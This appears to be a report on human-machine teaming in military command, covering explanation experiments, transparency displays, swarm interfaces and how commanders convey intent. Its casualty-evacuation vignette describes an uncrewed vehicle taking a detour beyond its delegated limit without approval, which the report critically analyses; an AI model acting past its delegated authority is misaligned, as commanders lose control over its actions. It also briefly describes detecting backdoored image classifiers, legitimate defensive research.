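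These results are good evidence that carelessness with AI is not a fixed human trait. But the mazes were unusually well suited to explanations, because every wrong answer contained a visible fault and participants had everything they needed to find it on the screen. The captain whose vehicle took the ridge track cannot check from her desk whether the bridge is down. If the vehicle's information about the bridge is wrong, its explanation will still be consistent and show no visible fault. A recent photograph of the bridge would help her more than a longer list of reasons.

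Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to judge an explanation by how users feel about it.

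### Person and machine together

If people judged perfectly when to follow a machine, adding a person to it would never make the results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, checked how often it does. They collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These gave 370 comparisons. To combine them, they converted each to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

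People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation that cared only about the measured score would therefore have done better, on average, to use only the stronger of the two.

The average combines very different results. The effect was negative in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and positive, though not significantly different from zero, in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The results depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Individual experiments show the same pattern.

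| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% | Bansal and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Judging beer reviews, with the AI's confidence shown | 82% | 84% | 89% | Bansal and colleagues |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues, citing earlier work |

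The hotel-review and bird results come from one experiment, which used the same screen layout, the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI for both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

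Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to any of this. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to pay less attention to explanations and more to the kind of task and the division of work. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because an average across many experiments combines explanations that are easy to check with ones that are not, and the maze studies suggest that these have different effects. Vaccaro and colleagues also expect explanations to interact with other factors, but say they had too few studies to detect this. Still, an army that wants to buy explanations to improve decisions can no longer assume that they will, and needs evidence from its own task.

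The user studies in DARPA's programme had 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them supervised. Turek, one of Gunning's colleagues, reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. These findings fit the experiments described above, as does a warning that measurements can change over time.

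Turek also reports that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong, particularly in unusual cases. Bansal and colleagues found the reverse on beer reviews and logic questions, as did Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on the flat with three bathrooms. Turek's slides give no effect sizes, so the finding is hard to weigh against theirs. Both could be true, depending on whether the user can recognise the mistake. On book reviews, Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were ones that people working alone rarely made. When an explanation points to the wrong sentence, a reader who already understands the review can spot the mistake, but a reader who is struggling may take the explanation as help.

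One of DARPA's successes involved expert users and a less hurried task. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, in which an attacker has tampered with the training so that a hidden trigger causes a wrong answer. The tool let a person generate altered images and test what might trigger the wrong answer. A person using it did better than the automated systems available in September 2020. The user was investigating the classifier itself, as an engineer would after an accident, and could keep testing explanations until one fit the results.

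### From single decisions to command

In more than 95 per cent of the human–AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. A staff officer using a program that recommends targets or supply routes is in much the same position, so the findings on persuasion and the effort of checking probably apply to her. Under mission command, the vehicle makes the decisions, and the captain may hear about them only afterwards. The captain decides beforehand whether to send the vehicle and what limits to set.

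For that decision, she needs to predict how the vehicle will behave in situations that neither of them has seen, and to know where it is likely to go wrong. The experiments offer limited help. A model was easier to predict when it was a formula with two facts, but no one can reduce a vehicle's software to two facts. The participants in Chromik and colleagues' study were closer to the captain's situation, because they had to work out a program's general behaviour from explanations of single cases. They did only a little better than chance, though they had spent less than ten minutes, on average, exploring the explanations. Seeing the results corrected their confidence. An operator who works with a vehicle for months also sees how her predictions turn out, but a commander at headquarters gets much less of this feedback.

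Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work between person and AI in advance, which is the nearest equivalent to delegation. Their combined effect was g = 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the effect of delegation could have ranged from moderate harm to large benefit.

Command also combines high stakes with little time. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account implies that an officer would check more when the stakes are high and less when time is short. They varied the difficulty of the mazes, the form of the explanation and the pay, so we can't tell from their results which effect would be stronger when an officer has 30 seconds to approve a route. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent about 17 seconds on a review and a minute on a logic question, but they had nothing else to attend to.

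Expertise does not guarantee caution either. Chromik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which data scientists took the output of explanation tools at face value and failed to use it to find problems in the data or the model, though their training should have made them harder to mislead than the average online participant. An officer's experience of ground and roads may help her notice a bad route, much as knowing about birds helps someone notice a misidentified one, but it is less likely to help her notice that a camera system has misclassified a shadow as a pedestrian.

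The findings are also old by the standards of AI. Most of the explanations these researchers tested were coloured cells, highlighted words, formulas and paths through mazes. The explanations for the logic questions come closest to what a language model now produces. One of the researchers shortened a textbook's explanation of each correct answer and wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong ones. People who read an argument for a wrong recommendation did worse than people who saw only a confidence figure. A language model can write such an argument for almost any answer, and the reasons it states are not always the ones that produced its answer, so it may mislead people at least as effectively. But an officer can question a language model or tell it to make the case against its own recommendation, which participants couldn't do with a fixed paragraph. If that makes mistakes easier to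 find, it could reduce overreliance, as the highlighted paths did in the large mazes.

These experiments mostly left out a second person, whom a headquarters could ask to review the vehicle's recommendation. If both officers read the same one-sided explanation, they may well make the same mistake. The third pricing experiment suggests a better procedure, in which the second officer plans a route before seeing the vehicle's choice or its reasons. The two officers could then look into any difference between that route and the vehicle's. This takes time, so it suits planning an operation better than carrying one out.

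## What the machine should show the commander

Once the vehicle is moving, nobody at headquarters has time to plan a second route and compare it with the vehicle's. The captain has a screen, other vehicles to watch and perhaps ten seconds to spare for this one. If the screen shows too little, she won't notice that the vehicle is heading for the wrong gate. She may also miss this if the screen shows everything the vehicle has recorded.

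Researchers usually discuss this problem as one of transparency, a word they define in several ways. Here it means making an agent's state, reasoning and expected behaviour available to others. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) divides transparency into two parts. Display transparency lets people follow what a system is doing in real time. Explainability gives them the reasons for an action or recommendation, usually after the system has chosen it.

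### Three levels of information

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. It builds on Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding their meaning and predicting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues reasoned that if a person needs all three to understand a situation, she also needs them to understand a machine acting in it. The table uses invented messages for a vehicle taking water to a village.

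| Level | What the display covers | Message on the captain's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and plan | "On main road, 4 km out. Goal: water at clinic by 15:00. Plan: turn onto ridge track." |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | "Bridge down. Ridge track 16 minutes, forest road 22. Must stay in radio range." |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and uncertainty | "Arrival 14:50, at worst 15:10. One chance in eight that mud closes the track." |

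With level 1 alone, the captain can see that the vehicle is about to leave the main road and check that it is pursuing the right goal. If she wanted the water to arrive without attracting attention, and the screen shows the goal only as a time and a place, she knows that part of her order is missing. The goal line is the closest thing on the display to a back brief, and it stays visible throughout the mission.

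Level 2 lets her object. For example, she may know that engineers opened a temporary bridge at noon and see from the message that the vehicle's information is older. Level 3 lets her plan around the vehicle, for example by warning the clinic that the water could be ten minutes late. A level 3 display normally includes the other two levels.

The model sorts information by content, not correctness, so a vehicle that has mistaken a culvert for the bridge can still fill in all three lines.

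In a 2018 revision, Chen and colleagues extended the model from machines that people supervise to machines that work as teammates, which they thought required transparency in both directions. Joseph Lyons had set out a similar idea in 2013. The National Academies list what this adds to the display: who is doing which task now, how fit each member is to do it, and how one member's work affects the others. The vehicle might show that it is waiting for the captain's permission to cross a ford. In the other direction, it would need a signal that she is busy with a casualty and can't reply for ten minutes. It might then do better to take a road that needs no permission.

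In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues make the general argument that people and artificial agents can work together better on shared goals when they better understand each other's capabilities, limits and circumstances. That is plausible, but the National Academies' committee said researchers still had to find out how valuable it is to make the person transparent to the machine.

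### What people did with each level

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the levels on people managing several uncrewed vehicles with the help of an intelligent agent. The agent's advice was sometimes bad, so the researchers could measure separately how often people correctly used it and how often they correctly rejected it. Adding the agent's reasoning to the basic level 1 display raised correct use by 11 per cent and correct rejection by 12 per cent. Adding uncertainty as well raised correct rejection by another 14 per cent, but correct use by only 2 per cent, which the researchers did not count as an increase. Participants trusted the agent more at the higher levels and reported no more workload.

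Explanations did worse than this in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, probably because they gave people a different kind of information. An argument for the ridge track gives the captain a reason to agree, but she has reason to look again if the machine warns her that mud may close it. People in the comparison group could also already see the AI's confidence, so the explanations had less to add.

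Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from displaying the machine's confidence, but they compared the human-machine team with whichever member did better alone, whereas Mercado and colleagues compared one display with another. A display could easily improve a captain's judgement and still leave her slower or less accurate than a good route planner working alone.

Other studies give the higher levels mixed support. Selkowitz and colleagues (2016, 2017) found that adding predictions improved situation awareness, performance and trust. Stowers and colleagues (2017) found that adding information about uncertainty improved performance but not trust. This is not a problem for a commander, because a display of the machine's uncertainty should lower trust when that uncertainty is serious.

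Wickens and colleagues (2022) reviewed 15 studies and found significant support for transparency as a remedy for out-of-the-loop problems. These occur when someone who has only been watching a machine is slow to notice a failure or take over, as a captain supervising a vehicle might be. But the National Academies' committee found that transparency studies vary widely in the information they display, so an overall benefit is a poor guide to what to put on the screen.

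The evidence on workload is mixed too. Kunze and colleagues (2019) found that showing uncertainty helped people take over from an automated system but increased their workload. At least five other studies found no increase. The committee reports that in Wright and colleagues (2016), the effect of the extra information depended partly on the operator's personality, and that too much of it sometimes did harm. The steady improvement that Mercado and colleagues found from level to level therefore can't continue indefinitely. At some point, reading another line of reasoning takes more attention than it is worth, and that point differs between people.

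### Which uncertainty to show

Designers often reduce uncertainty to one figure, such as "82 per cent confident". Endsley and Jones (2012) distinguish four kinds of uncertainty, and a route to the village could involve all four.

The data may be doubtful because the only report of the fallen bridge is two hours old. Good data may still be ambiguous, for example when a dark patch on the track could be mud or shadow. It may be unclear how the situation will develop, because rain is forecast. The decision may be uncertain even when everything else is clear, because the ridge track usually gets a vehicle there in time but not always.

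The captain can do something different about each of these. She can ask a drone for a fresh photograph of the bridge or look at the dark patch herself, but she can only allow for the rain. A single percentage doesn't show her which response would help. According to *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a dashboard full of confidence scores and reasons may satisfy a formal requirement for explainability while giving operators no real way to verify, contest or correct the underlying classification.

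Confidence figures can also slow people down. Selcon (1990) found that people took longer to decide when a system reported high confidence in its recommendations. This may happen because several options look equally good. If the ridge track and the forest road are both marked 90 per cent, the figures don't help the captain choose between them.

A harder problem is that a machine may fail to detect when it has reached the limits of what it can do. The National Academies' committee wanted particular attention paid to such systems. The vehicle that has never encountered a man carrying a sheet of plywood may report an empty road with high confidence. So level 3 seems the most useful for rejecting bad advice and also the one a supplier is most likely to get wrong. An army buying such a display should ask how often events with a stated chance of one in eight happened in trials.

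### From one vehicle to a swarm

The captain in these examples has one vehicle. A swarm may have hundreds of members, and she can't read three levels of information about each.

Hepworth and colleagues' 2020 human-swarm-teaming transparency and trust architecture (HST3) places interpretability, explainability and predictability under transparency. In their account, transparency contributes to situation awareness, which in turn lets people and swarms work together effectively and with trust.

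A search for a missing patrol by thirty drones can illustrate the three terms in their everyday sense. The captain could receive thirty positions, headings and speeds that are accurate but useless to her. Interpretability requires giving her the same information in terms she works with, such as "search line across the valley, moving north". When the line starts to bend, explainability requires telling her why. Wind has slowed the drones on the western side, and their neighbours are keeping their distance from them. Predictability requires telling her what the bend will lead to. The line will reach the reservoir at 14:20 and leave a strip 200 metres wide unsearched.

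Explainability and predictability correspond roughly to levels 2 and 3 of the SAT model. Interpretability has no level of its own but matters at every level, because the captain can't use a current state, a reason or a forecast that she can't interpret. She couldn't interpret the message "Route 2 rejected, cost 41", for example.

Explaining a swarm is harder than explaining thirty single robots. *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (2023), which lists requirements drawn from questioning swarm experts, points out that the behaviour of the whole need not be the sum of what its members do. Each drone in the valley followed a rule such as "stay forty metres from your neighbours", and none of them had a rule for bending the line. Explaining the spacing rule would accurately describe every drone, but it wouldn't tell the captain why the line bent or where the gap will be.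 *Crisis Governance at the Joints* adds that the way a swarm combines its sensor data determines whether anyone can explain the result. Designers therefore need to agree early on what an interpretable output would be, because adding explanations to a finished swarm is much harder.

*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) sorts the other information the interface has to carry into five groups of indicators: mission performance, human-swarm interaction, mission complexity, the swarm's automation, and the operator's state. The last group is for the system to use, since it can adapt to an overloaded operator only if it has some measure of the overload.

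*On the Premise of a Swarm Guidance Ontology for Human-Swarm Teaming* argues that transparency requires continuous interpretation of the exchanges between person and swarm, so that both can form a shared understanding. It proposes supporting this with an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. An entry for "hold", for instance, could record that an infantry officer and a route planner mean different things by it.

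How much detail to show depends on how many drones the commander oversees. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), which describes a system for drones in emergency response, holds that the operator of several agents needs to understand exactly what each one is doing. That is reasonable for four drones but impossible for three hundred. Beyond some number, the display has to show many drones as a single unit, and the designer has to choose which differences between them to leave out.

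### How much detail is worth its cost

The information bottleneck, a method from information theory, is a mathematical way of making that choice. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) tested whether the method's two quantities track what people understand and how hard they have to work.

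Call the full details X, the thing the person needs to predict Y, and the simplified description she receives Z. The information bottleneck method looks for the Z that maximises

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

The description's informativeness, I(Y;Z), is the number of bits it contains about what the commander needs to predict. Its complexity, I(X;Z), is the number of bits it retains about the original details. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. β sets how heavily the method penalizes complexity. When β is small, the method keeps every useful distinction. As β grows, it groups more details together, even if the description becomes less informative.

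Suppose a vehicle will take one of four equally likely roads, and the captain wants to know whether it will be late. It is never late on roads A and B, late half the time on C, and always late on D. The vehicle's software could describe the roads in several ways.

| Description | Complexity | Informativeness | Score when β = 0.1 | Score when β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D separately | 2.00 bits | 0.70 bits | 0.50 | −0.10 |
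| "Clear" (A, B), "doubtful" (C), "slow" (D) | 1.50 bits | 0.70 bits | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| "Clear" (A, B), "risky" (C, D) | 1.00 bit | 0.55 bits | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| No distinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Naming A and B separately is never worthwhile, because the difference between them doesn't affect lateness. Whether to separate C from D depends on how busy the captain is. When she is less busy, she should get three labels ("A or B", "C" and "D"), and when she is busier, two ("A or B" and "C or D").

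Informativeness treats all errors alike, but confusing a 16-minute road with a 17-minute one matters less than confusing it with one that is under fire. Sanneman and colleagues therefore instead measured distortion, the average squared error in a person's best guess from the description. If a display gives the same colour to two squares worth 8 and 4 points, the best guess for each is 6, and the distortion is 4. If the squares are worth 8 and 7, the best guess is 7.5 and the distortion is 0.25.

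The experiments used simple tasks. In one, participants crossed a grid of 25 squares, each with a value between −1 and 1, and tried to collect as much value as possible. In one version the values fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other they were random. In a second task, participants crossed a grid of coloured samples, where each colour had a value. The explanation was a heat map that grouped the squares or colours into one to eight regions.

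A more complex map is usually also more accurate. To separate the effects of complexity and accuracy, the researchers included maps designed to predict the wrong thing. One, for example, divided the grid into vertical strips. It was as complex as a good map but had little to do with the values.

They tested understanding in two ways. Participants ranked items by value, and their score was the number of ordered pairs their ranking shared with the true one, divided by the number of distinct ordered pairs across both. Someone who ranks the items A, C, B when the true order is A, B, C shares two of four pairs and scores 0.5. Participants also drew the best path they could find. If the best possible path earns 10 points and the worst loses 10, a path that earns 6 falls short by 4 of a possible 20 points and scores 0.8. For workload, participants filled in NASA's Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

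Fifty-one people did the grid task and 47 did the colour task, and the analysis kept 45 people from each. The table shows rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1.

| Task | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random values | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, values by distance | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smooth values | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
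| Colours, stepped values | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

People understood less when the map was less accurate, most clearly on the ranking test. That was almost inevitable, since someone who sees two squares in the same colour can't rank them. The link between complexity and workload is more interesting but weaker. It was significant in only one of the four cases, although it became significant in both tasks when the researchers combined each person's two answers and accounted for some people reporting more effort than others.

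The path scores in the colour task may have failed because some participants found the best path by guessing. Sanneman and colleagues also suggest that the layout may have played a part. In the grid task, the heat map covered the grid that people had to cross, while in the colour task they had to look up each colour on one chart and apply it to another. The same number of bits can evidently take more effort to use in one layout than in another, and the formula doesn't account for this. For the captain, risk levels drawn on the map she is already using should work better than a correct table beside it.

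Sanneman and colleagues suggest that a designer could set the highest acceptable workload, find the corresponding complexity, and then choose the description with the least distortion. This is not yet practical for a vehicle. They assumed access to the true values, but a vehicle with learned software may have no values that anyone can list. Their exact method also slows considerably as the number of places grows. Finally, their participants had no time limit and no other tasks, whereas most of a captain's workload comes from things other than this screen.

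Even so, the distinction between complexity and distortion is useful without the mathematics. Critics of a crowded display tend to ask for fewer items. But the vertical strips were as simple as a good map and much less useful. A display with fewer items can leave the captain just as ignorant, and she may not notice because it is easy to read.

### When to show it

Information that is welcome in a briefing may be useless under fire. The National Academies' committee thought that in fast military operations people would mostly decide from the live display. Explanations would mainly improve their understanding of how the system works, which would help them in later decisions. When there is time to review a recommendation before acting on it, both the display and the explanations could affect the decision.

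The committee also reports a disagreement about how much to rely on the live display. Some researchers argue that the display matters more when machines keep learning, because what an operator learned about the machine earlier may be out of date. Others, including Miller (2021), reply that people in demanding situations are too busy to assess an AI system, so transparency has to come beforehand, in training and planning, or afterwards, in the review.

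Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different information. An operator can learn only during the mission that the bridge fell at 11:20, but she can learn in training that the vehicle treats long grass as passable and shouldn't have to read that on a screen. If the software has changed since she last used the vehicle, a short notice of the changes would help her more than a longer live display.

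*Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends explanations that are selective, suited to the receiver's role and delivered just in time, with a concise reason on the dashboard during the operation. Someone or something must then decide when an explanation is needed. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) reproduce Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 ten-step scale of automation, in which several of the upper steps differ mainly in who decides when the person is informed. At step 6, the computer gives the person a limited time to veto an action. At step 7, it acts and always informs her afterward. At step 8, it informs her only if she asks, and at step 9, only if it decides to.

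A good lieutenant works at step 9 much of the time. He doesn't radio the captain about every fallen branch, but he does call when a detour will make him late for something she cares about. For a vehicle to do this, its software must estimate what she already knows and what she is relying on. If the estimate is wrong, the vehicle may fail to report a problem, and she will have no way to tell from its silence that anything is wrong. Step 7 is safer but interrupts her more. A sensible compromise would be for the captain to list in her order the events that require a report, as commanders already do with human subordinates, and look up everything else when she needs it.

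### Depending on the machine

What people need to see also depends on how closely they work with the machine. A firefighter searching the ground floor while a robot searches the first floor needs to know which rooms the robot has finished. If they are carrying a stretcher together, he needs to know when the robot is about to turn left. Researchers call this mutual need "interdependence".

In his Delft doctoral dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) used simulated environments to compare agents that disclosed information with agents that also clarified it. The comparison followed the distinction between transparency and explainability that he and his colleagues had drawn in 2021. The effect of disclosure and clarification on teamwork varied with how much the person and the agent depended on each other. Testing a display on people who hardly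 need the machine may therefore be a poor guide to how it affects people who can't do the job without the machine.

He also found what he calls first evidence that interdependence affects how well people calibrate their trust. Acting jointly with an agent seemed to help people match their trust to what it could do. This agrees with research cited by Hepworth and colleagues in their 2026 paper on command, in which a robot's performance and attributes influenced trust more than the person's characteristics or the surroundings. If these findings hold, a captain who wants to know how far to trust a vehicle might learn more from an exercise alongside it than from any display, though mission command gives her few such chances once an operation has begun.

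Verhagen's work on morally sensitive decisions bears more directly on command. People preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy, and they took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences of a decision. In an army the captain is responsible either way, but a captain who has read "this route passes the school at 15:10, when the children leave" will find it harder to treat the outcome as the machine's doing. This is a reason to show consequences even when they wouldn't change her choice.

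These results come from pairs of one person and one agent, mostly in simulation, and Verhagen lists both as limitations. He took the ideas further by building TEAMS, a robot system for firefighters. Crews often steer such robots by camera, which is of little use in thick smoke. TEAMS proposes an intermediate destination, explains the choice and drives towards it on its own.

The operator can judge the next stage of the route while the robot is already moving, so the explanation comes in time to act on and nobody has to stop to read it. A military vehicle could work the same way, showing the captain its route for the next few hundred metres and leaving her free to object. This works only if each stretch is long enough for her to read the message and short enough that a mistake partway through does little damage.

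## How intent reaches the machine, and tests of two-way exchange

A route on the captain's screen shows her what the vehicle will do. To choose a good route, the vehicle needs information about what she wants, what she would give up to get it, and whether she is free to answer a question. Holder and colleagues note that far fewer studies have looked at this flow of information from person to machine than at the reverse. They also point out that machines are worse than people at noticing when somebody needs information but hasn't asked for it.

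### What each side should know about the other

In *Being Transparent about Transparency*, Lyons (2013), who worked for the US Air Force, objected that researchers had reduced transparency to a robot's explanations of its own behaviour. He listed six kinds of information, which he called models. Four cover what a robot should tell people about itself and its surroundings. The other two cover the information it should have about those people, and should show them that it has. The table gives an example of each model for a flying search-and-rescue robot.

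| Model | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | What the robot is for and how it generally treats people | It may override an order, and users know when and why |
| Task | Its current goal, progress, abilities and errors | It is checking a victim for signs of life |
| Analytical | How it reaches decisions | It combines satellite pictures with ground sensors |
| Environment | Terrain, weather, threats and time limits | It has climbed to avoid gunfire, and its sensors work less well up there |
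| Teamwork | Who does what, and how much freedom the robot has | It chooses the route, and the operator decides when to send people in |
| Human state | The person's workload, emotions and fatigue | The operator is overloaded, so it offers to take on more |

If the robot hovers over one spot for several minutes, an operator who knows it is looking for signs of life will leave it alone, but one who thinks it is on its way home will suspect a fault. The analytical model helps when an operator hears that someone has tampered with the ground sensors. She can take over the navigation, but only if she knows that the robot relies on those sensors.

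Lyons expected people to learn much of this in training, especially what the robot is for and how it makes decisions. He also advised caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because deep familiarity could change how much people rely on it. This criticism fairly applies to most experiments on explanation, whose participants had rarely spent an hour with the system.

Lyons writes that a robot needs information about its user's goals, but neither of the two models of the human on his list covers them. A vehicle could have information that the captain is tired and that she approves all river crossings, but none about her wanting the village to have water before dark. In a follow-up, Lyons and Havig hold that people and machines need shared intent as well as shared awareness.

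### Telling the machine something new

Machines lack some knowledge that only people on the spot have. In *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, Preece and Cerutti (2019) call the ability to give a system new knowledge "tellability" and pair it with explainability. Explanations give people grounds for confidence in the system, and giving it new knowledge lets the whole team adapt faster. Their setting is a military coalition whose members may have to use one another's cameras, microphones and software at short notice.

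In one example, software monitoring a public market through security cameras detects what looks like an outbreak of violence. It retrieves recent sound recordings from the same place and finds rhythmic chanting. The people are performing a harmless dance from the region. The software might learn to recognise the dance with enough examples, but here it passes the pictures and sound to an experienced person who knows the local culture.

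When a person tells the system what it has seen, the effect depends on how the software stores knowledge. A program that reasons with explicit rules can add a new rule. A neural network has no obvious place to put a sentence, so engineers usually have to retrain it on examples they may not have. Preece and Cerutti therefore favour hybrids. They cite one in which a neural network labels what is in the video and a separate logic program works out what kind of event is happening. A person could correct the logic without changing the network.

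She needs an explanation to do this well. If the system shows her that the violent-looking movements set off the alarm, she knows which inference to correct. But she could correct it too broadly. For example, a rule that chanting means dancing would make the system miss the next riot in which people chant. Before accepting the rule, the system could show her which past alarms it would have cancelled. This would serve as a back brief for new knowledge.

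Preece and Cerutti describe scenarios and a research programme, so their paper is evidence that soldiers would have a use for tellability. They don't test whether soldiers would tell the machine the right things under pressure.

### A casualty evacuation

In their 2026 chapter, Hepworth and colleagues use a fictional casualty evacuation to show how a commander might give a machine her intent. An enemy munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious. Medics control the bleeding and request urgent evacuation because he needs surgery. Headquarters refuses to send aircraft because the enemy has surface-to-air weapons nearby. Evacuating him on foot or in a crewed vehicle would take more soldiers out of the fight and endanger them, so the commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle.

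The commander briefs the vehicle aloud on the priorities, the limits and the end state, which is to get the soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, carries the highest risk of detection and may draw fire onto the rest of the unit. The second runs under trees and carries a moderate risk of detection, but debris often blocks it. The third is well hidden, but so steep and narrow that the vehicle might run out of energy. For each route, the commander sees the journey time, the chance of detection, the energy needed, the chance of mechanical failure and an estimate of complexity, and can adjust the settings to see how they affect one another.

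The commander picks the second route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report immediately if its exposure rises above nominal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, it must "notify me with a recommendation". The vehicle gives its back brief and sets off.

The track is drier than expected, and the vehicle raises dust that could give it away. It slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, and tells the commander, who agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle sends a message giving that figure, warning of mechanical wear and reporting that the casualty is stable. The message doesn't get through. The vehicle sends a second one, saying that it is in a communications dead zone and is going ahead. It is partway round the detour when word reaches the commander,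 who approves the change of route. The soldier arrives at the field hospital alive.

### What the order leaves open

A vehicle can't act on a briefing until its software has sorted the contents into goals, constraints and events that require a report. The table sorts the commander's order this way and lists what the software would still have to resolve.

| Part of the order | Type | Still to settle |
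|---|---|---|
| Get the soldier to surgery | Goal | What to change if his condition worsens |
| Follow the second route | Constraint | Whether the vehicle may leave it without asking |
| Put concealment before speed, within the time allowed | Preference with a limit | How many minutes a given amount of cover is worth |
| Report at once if exposure is above nominal | Reporting trigger | Whether to keep moving, stop or hide |
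| Notify and recommend if a detour adds more than 5% | Reporting trigger | Whether to wait for a reply |

Taken literally, the last instruction lets the vehicle drive round the tree as long as it tells the commander. But people usually make a recommendation to someone who can turn it down, which suggests that the vehicle should wait for the commander's decision. Hepworth and colleagues take this stricter view in their narration, where they treat 5 per cent as the limit of what the commander has delegated and call the detour originally unapproved.

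The two readings lead to nearly the same behaviour while the radio works, but not in the dead zone. If the order only requires a report, the vehicle should take the detour and keep trying to send its message. If the order limits its authority, it should wait beside the tree with a badly injured man on board, or drive back to where it last had a signal. Under a third reading, the vehicle requests permission first and goes ahead if nobody answers. The vehicle in the story comes closest to this, but nobody has told it how long to wait, and it hardly waits at all.

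Hepworth and colleagues defend the vehicle's choice of the detour by citing the commander's intent, which was to save the soldier's life, stay hidden and avoid delay. A human lieutenant would probably get credit for the same decision. But the story makes the decision easy, because the casualty is stable, the detour offers cover and the commander turns out to agree. If the commander had known that another platoon was hiding along the detour, the same reasoning would have led the vehicle through that platoon's position.

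The 5 per cent figure has other problems. If the planned journey takes an hour, the limit is three minutes, and the detour adds four minutes and twelve seconds. Including the earlier slowdown brings the total to as much as six minutes, or 10 per cent, but the story doesn't say whether the vehicle should add the two delays together. The trigger also applies only when the vehicle leaves its route. If it drove slowly along the planned route and arrived 20 minutes late, it would not have to report the delay. And although the vehicle monitors the soldier's vital signs, no trigger in the order concerns them. An instruction such as "he must reach the surgeon by 15:40, and tell me if his pulse weakens" would have worked better than a percentage.

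The back brief in the story would not expose any of this, because a vehicle can repeat the 5 per cent rule perfectly under all three readings. A better back brief would describe a case in which the readings differ: "If a detour adds 7 per cent and I can't reach you, I will take it and report when I can." The commander could then agree, or tell the vehicle to try the radio for two minutes first.

Software could find such cases by listing the plausible readings of an order and searching for situations in which they lead to different actions. This resembles model reconciliation, except that it compares possible readings of the commander's order. Blocked tracks and lost signals are both likely in a wood, so the software should rank that combination near the top. A commander under fire might have time for only one or two questions, so the vehicle would have to choose them well.

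### A command language with three verbs

The commander's ambiguity came from ordinary English, and one remedy is a smaller language for people and machines to share. In *JSwarm*, Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet (2022) modelled such a language on Jingulu, an Aboriginal language from Australia's Northern Territory. Jingulu has only three main verbs, roughly "do", "go" and "come", which attach to roots that carry the specific meaning. To look at someone is roughly to "see-do", and to bring something is roughly to "have-come".

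This suits swarms because programs often steer them by attraction and repulsion. In the JSwarm language, "come" stands for attraction to a point, "go" for repulsion from one, and "do" for staying put. The example is a robot sheepdog that herds simulated sheep, with a command such as:

`Dog1.Come((x = 40,y = 40).0.30).Collecting(NULL.0.20).Sheep5`

The subject is Dog1, which has to move to the point (40, 40). The next two numbers are the delay, 0 seconds, and the duration, 30 seconds. The dog then spends 20 seconds collecting Sheep5, with no separate location for that step. Other sentences describe a state, such as how long the dog has been driving the herd, or an intent, such as `Dog1.Do.Herd.Herd1`.

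The dog can also use the language to report. In a worked example, a stray sheep stands at (20, 20) and the centre of the flock is at (50, 50). The dog announces that it is going to (15, 15), which puts the stray directly between the dog and the flock. Sheep move away from dogs, so approaching from there pushes the stray towards the others. The dog then announces that it is collecting the sheep in the direction of (50, 50), and repeats this until the sheep rejoins the flock or the dog drifts out of position.

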